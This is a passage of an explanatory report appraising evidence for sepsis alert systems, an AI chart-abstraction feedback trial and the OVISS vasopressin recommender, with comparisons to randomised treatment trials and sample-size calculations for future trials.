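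It is also hard to show whether early alerts change doctors' decisions or how soon patients get antibiotics without a large investment, especially in community hospitals, according to STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025). Of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to care or patients after staff began using the alert.

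### Randomised trials of alerts

Randomisation removes the problem of doctors who were already suspicious, because chance decides who gets the alert. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two such trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, a warning in the record also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the warning, since a second person was responsible for getting the drug to the patient.

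The other trial, in Thailand, compared 256 patients whose doctors had a machine-learning alert with 318 whose doctors did not. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time to antibiotics was only slightly shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Doctors there were already quick, so the alert could save little time, and a four-minute difference is unlikely to have a measurable effect on survival.

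The largest randomised trial is SCREEN, led by Yaseen Arabi of King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh and reported in HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). It tested a simple rule without machine learning, which triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alert first ran silently on all the wards, which were in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers then made it visible on one group of wards after another, in random order, a design known as a stepped wedge.

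Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, summarises the results for 60,055 patients:

| Outcome | Visible alert | Silent alert | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Needed a vasopressor | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
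| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

In the first row, the death rates are almost the same, but the adjusted ratio shows 15% fewer deaths with the alert. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the alert come from the early months and most patients with it from the late ones. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the later patients included more people with covid-19 (11.8% against 5.2%) and more with weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%). After correcting for the change over time, the statistical model estimates that more of the patients with the alert would have died without it.

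This design requires the correction, but the entire benefit depends on it, and it had to account for a pandemic. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that a benefit this small should not change hospital practice. It also criticises the use of deaths in hospital as the main outcome, since a patient who leaves hospital alive and dies a week later counts as a survivor.

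SCREEN shows more clearly that staff saw the alerts and changed what they did. Doctors acknowledged visible alerts for 72% of flagged patients, and 14.4% of patients with a visible alert received intravenous fluid within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with a silent alert. The extra dialysis and infections may have resulted from treating more people, although the pandemic could also have affected these results.

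Across all types of alert, the evidence is favourable but weak. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, found lower mortality where emergency departments used alerts. It also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish studies showing faster antibiotic treatment, so its estimate of the average time saved is probably too large.

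### Feedback on whether doctors followed the rules

A 2026 trial instead used AI after the patient's care was over. American hospitals have to report how often they meet SEP-1, a national quality measure for sepsis. It requires doctors to complete a list of steps on time, including a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics and, for some patients, 30 mL of fluid per kilogram. Missing one step counts as failing the whole measure. Nguyen and colleagues put average compliance at about 49% of cases.

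Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego to the usual process or to feedback from a language model. The model assessed from each patient's record at discharge whether the care had met SEP-1, and its assessments matched those of experts 92% of the time. Physicians with feedback met the measure for 82.9% of their patients, compared with 70.1% for physicians without it. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 301 patients the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

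Physicians who rated the trial for KT+, a McMaster University service, gave it four out of seven, and one warned of bias after randomisation. The researchers had randomised doctors but analysed only patients who met the criteria for SEP-1. The doctors knew which group they were in, which could have influenced which patients ended up in the analysis. The analysis included 180 patients in the feedback group and 121 in the control group.

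This could have a large effect. In the control group, 85 of 121 patients (70%) received care that met the measure. Suppose that doctors in the feedback group had treated 121 similar patients in the same way, but had also recorded sepsis in 59 easy cases, all of which met the measure. Compliance would then be 144 of 180, or 80%, without better care for any patient. The example is extreme, and a few busy doctors in one group could also explain the imbalance, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

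The biggest gap was in the fluid requirement, which doctors failed to meet for 1.7% of patients with feedback and 13.2% without. Boussina and colleagues say that this item is sensitive to documentation, so some of the gain may come from better notes instead of more fluid. It is also unclear how much following the measure helps patients. Nguyen and colleagues cite a large study of American patients on Medicare in which mortality was lower when care met SEP-1. But they point out that doctors can also fail to meet the measure because a case is complicated, and that some of the required steps have little evidence behind them.

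### The evidence on treatment advice

There is much less evidence on recommenders. Raszke (2026), in *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 30 publications that described benefits for patients from machine-learning tools in sepsis, including alerts. Of the 20 quantitative studies, 13 used only past records. The review counted general observations as well as measured outcomes as benefits, did not grade the quality of the studies, and covered publications only up to March 2023. It lists benefits that researchers have reported or expect, so it can't show that the tools produce them. Raszke describes real-world use of these tools as negligible, and notes that none of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the FDA's list in April 2025 was specifically for intensive care.

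*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), is the strongest study of a recommender so far. It covers only when to add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. The researchers trained a program on hourly data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. For each hour, its options were to start vasopressin or wait. Its reward combined survival with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. They then tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

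| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (μg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |

The researchers checked hour by hour whether the test patients' doctors had done what the rule advised. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died, so if agreement had caused the difference, mortality would have fallen to roughly 36%. Agreement was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment.

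The 0.81 measures agreement with the rule, which includes holding back vasopressin when the rule advises waiting, but news reports often describe it as a benefit of earlier vasopressin. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, rightly said that the study doesn't prove that the program makes better choices than doctors do, but she went too far in saying that it shows better outcomes when doctors start vasopressin earlier. As a check, the researchers examined a crude policy of starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Following that policy was not associated with fewer deaths (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). Simple rules based on lactate, norepinephrine dose or low blood pressure were associated with more deaths than the doctors' own choices.

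Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than most to look for hidden confounding. One of their measures, the E-value, is the strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain the result away. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which gives 0.9. Its inverse, RR, is 1.11, and the E-value is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

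An unrecorded factor would therefore have to make both agreement with the rule and death about 46% more or less likely. Such factors are easy to imagine in septic shock. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons drained it. A doctor's sense that a patient is dying could also affect both agreement and death.

Another check was whether agreement predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment could influence. It didn't, but the check can't detect confounding by severity, because severely ill patients are as likely to die in an odd hour as in an even one.

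The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour windows, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11). They had no medical reason to prefer one of these settings to another, so a benefit that appears only with some of them is fragile. However, the rule gave similar results in three separate sets of hospitals. The researchers also compared its advice and estimated benefit by sex, race and age, which few developers of sepsis recommenders have done, and found no significant differences. They say that the rule needs a randomised trial before doctors use it.

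### What randomised trials of the same treatments found

Randomised trials have tested vasopressin and fluid strategies without software. VASST, published in 2008, gave patients already on norepinephrine either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. VANISH, published in 2016, compared the two drugs early in septic shock. CLASSIC compared restricted fluid with usual care in intensive care units. CLOVERS compared early vasopressors and little fluid with more liberal fluid use in emergency departments.

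| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the tested strategy | Deaths in the comparison group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VASST, vasopressin | 778 | 35.4% | 39.3% | −3.9 (−10.7 to 2.9) |
| VANISH, early vasopressin | 409 | 30.9% | 27.5% | 3.4 (−5.4 to 12.3) |
| CLASSIC, restricted fluid | 1,554 | 42.3% | 42.1% | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS, restricted fluid | 1,563 | 14.0% | 14.9% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |

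The vasopressin trials counted deaths within 28 days, and the fluid trials within 90. None of the four showed a difference in mortality. The two vasopressin trials estimated effects in opposite directions, and their intervals are wide enough to include the five-point benefit that OVISS suggests, so they don't refute it.

Kalimouttou and colleagues find some support in VASST, where vasopressin seemed to help patients with less severe shock. But the test of whether the effect differed by severity gave p = 0.10, and subgroup differences with such weak evidence are often due to chance. VANISH is the closer comparison because its doctors started vasopressin early, and it found no sign of fewer deaths. Unlike the OVISS rule, neither trial varied the timing of vasopressin with the patient's condition.

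The fluid trials are more informative because the groups differed by about two litres of fluid and still had nearly the same mortality. The investigators stopped CLOVERS after enrolling about two-thirds of the planned patients because it was very unlikely to find a benefit. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, most patients in such trials had received about 30 mL/kg before they joined, so the results concern later doses.

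Tailoring treatment to each patient could reduce deaths even when two strategies have the same average mortality. For example, if half of patients had a 28% risk of death with little fluid and 32% with a lot, and the other half had the reverse, a trial of the two strategies would find 30% mortality in both groups. How much a tool could reduce mortality depends on how often it chooses the better strategy for each patient, compared with doctors.

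| Right choice for | Mortality |
|---|---|
| 50% of patients (chance) | 30.0% |
| 60% of patients (say, doctors alone) | 29.6% |
| 75% of patients (say, a good tool) | 29.0% |
| All patients | 28.0% |

On these figures, perfect advice that doctors always followed would save two patients in 100 compared with choosing treatment at random. A good tool would save fewer than one in 100 compared with doctors' own decisions. The gain could be larger if the effect of fluid varies more between patients than assumed here, but nobody has shown that it does. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, doctors who tailored treatment to bedside signs shortened the time patients spent on organ support, which suggests that any effect of tailoring on deaths is modest.

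### How many patients a trial would need

The smaller the effect, the more patients a trial needs to detect it. If p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the tool, the number of patients in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 30% to 28%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2016) / 0.0004, or about 8,100 patients per arm.

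That assumes the tool changes every patient's treatment. In the 2023 think-aloud study, the AI Clinician influenced 27 of 72 decisions, a little over a third. If the tool changes treatment for one patient in three, and only those patients benefit, the average fall shrinks from 2 points to 0.67. The sample-size formula divides by the square of this difference, so a trial needs about nine times as many patients.

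| Scenario | Deaths without the tool | Deaths with it | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OVISS result, taken at face value | 41% | 36% | 1,500 |
| The AI Clinician developers' hope of 10% fewer deaths | 30% | 27% | 3,500 |
| A two-point fall | 30% | 28% | 8,100 |
| The same benefit, with treatment changed for half of patients | 30% | 29% | 33,000 |
| The same benefit, with treatment changed for a third of patients | 30% | 29.3% | 74,000 |

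The last scenario needs 148,000 patients in total, more than twice as many as SCREEN. If each intensive-care unit admitted 500 patients with sepsis a year, 100 units would have to take part for about three years.

These figures assume that researchers randomise individual patients. A doctor who learns from the tool's advice on one patient may then treat patients in the comparison group differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole units, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The number of patients needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 3, and a trial to detect a two-point fall needs 24,000 patients per arm.

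Researchers can make a trial smaller by including only patients for whom the tool and the doctor disagree. The software would run silently until the doctor had entered a plan. If the tool disagreed with the plan, a computer would decide at random whether to show the advice. Suppose the tool disagrees with the doctor for two-thirds of patients, and doctors accept the advice in half of those cases. Showing the advice then changes treatment for a third of all patients. In a trial limited to disagreements, it changes treatment for half of the patients, so the trial needs 33,000 patients per arm instead of 74,000.

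A narrow rule with a large claimed effect is much easier to test. The OVISS rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%, so a trial would change treatment for more than half of patients even if doctors sometimes refused. If the true benefit were about 2.5 percentage points, half of the benefit estimated from the records, each arm would need roughly 6,000 patients. That is large for an intensive care trial, but several countries could run one together.

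Researchers can also detect smaller effects by measuring an outcome such as days alive without organ support. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 needed only 1,467 patients because it counted time on life support as well as deaths. Patients care about leaving the ventilator sooner, so a recommender that achieved this would be worthwhile. But a drug or dose can shorten organ support without preventing deaths, so developers who claim their tool saves lives would still need the larger trial.
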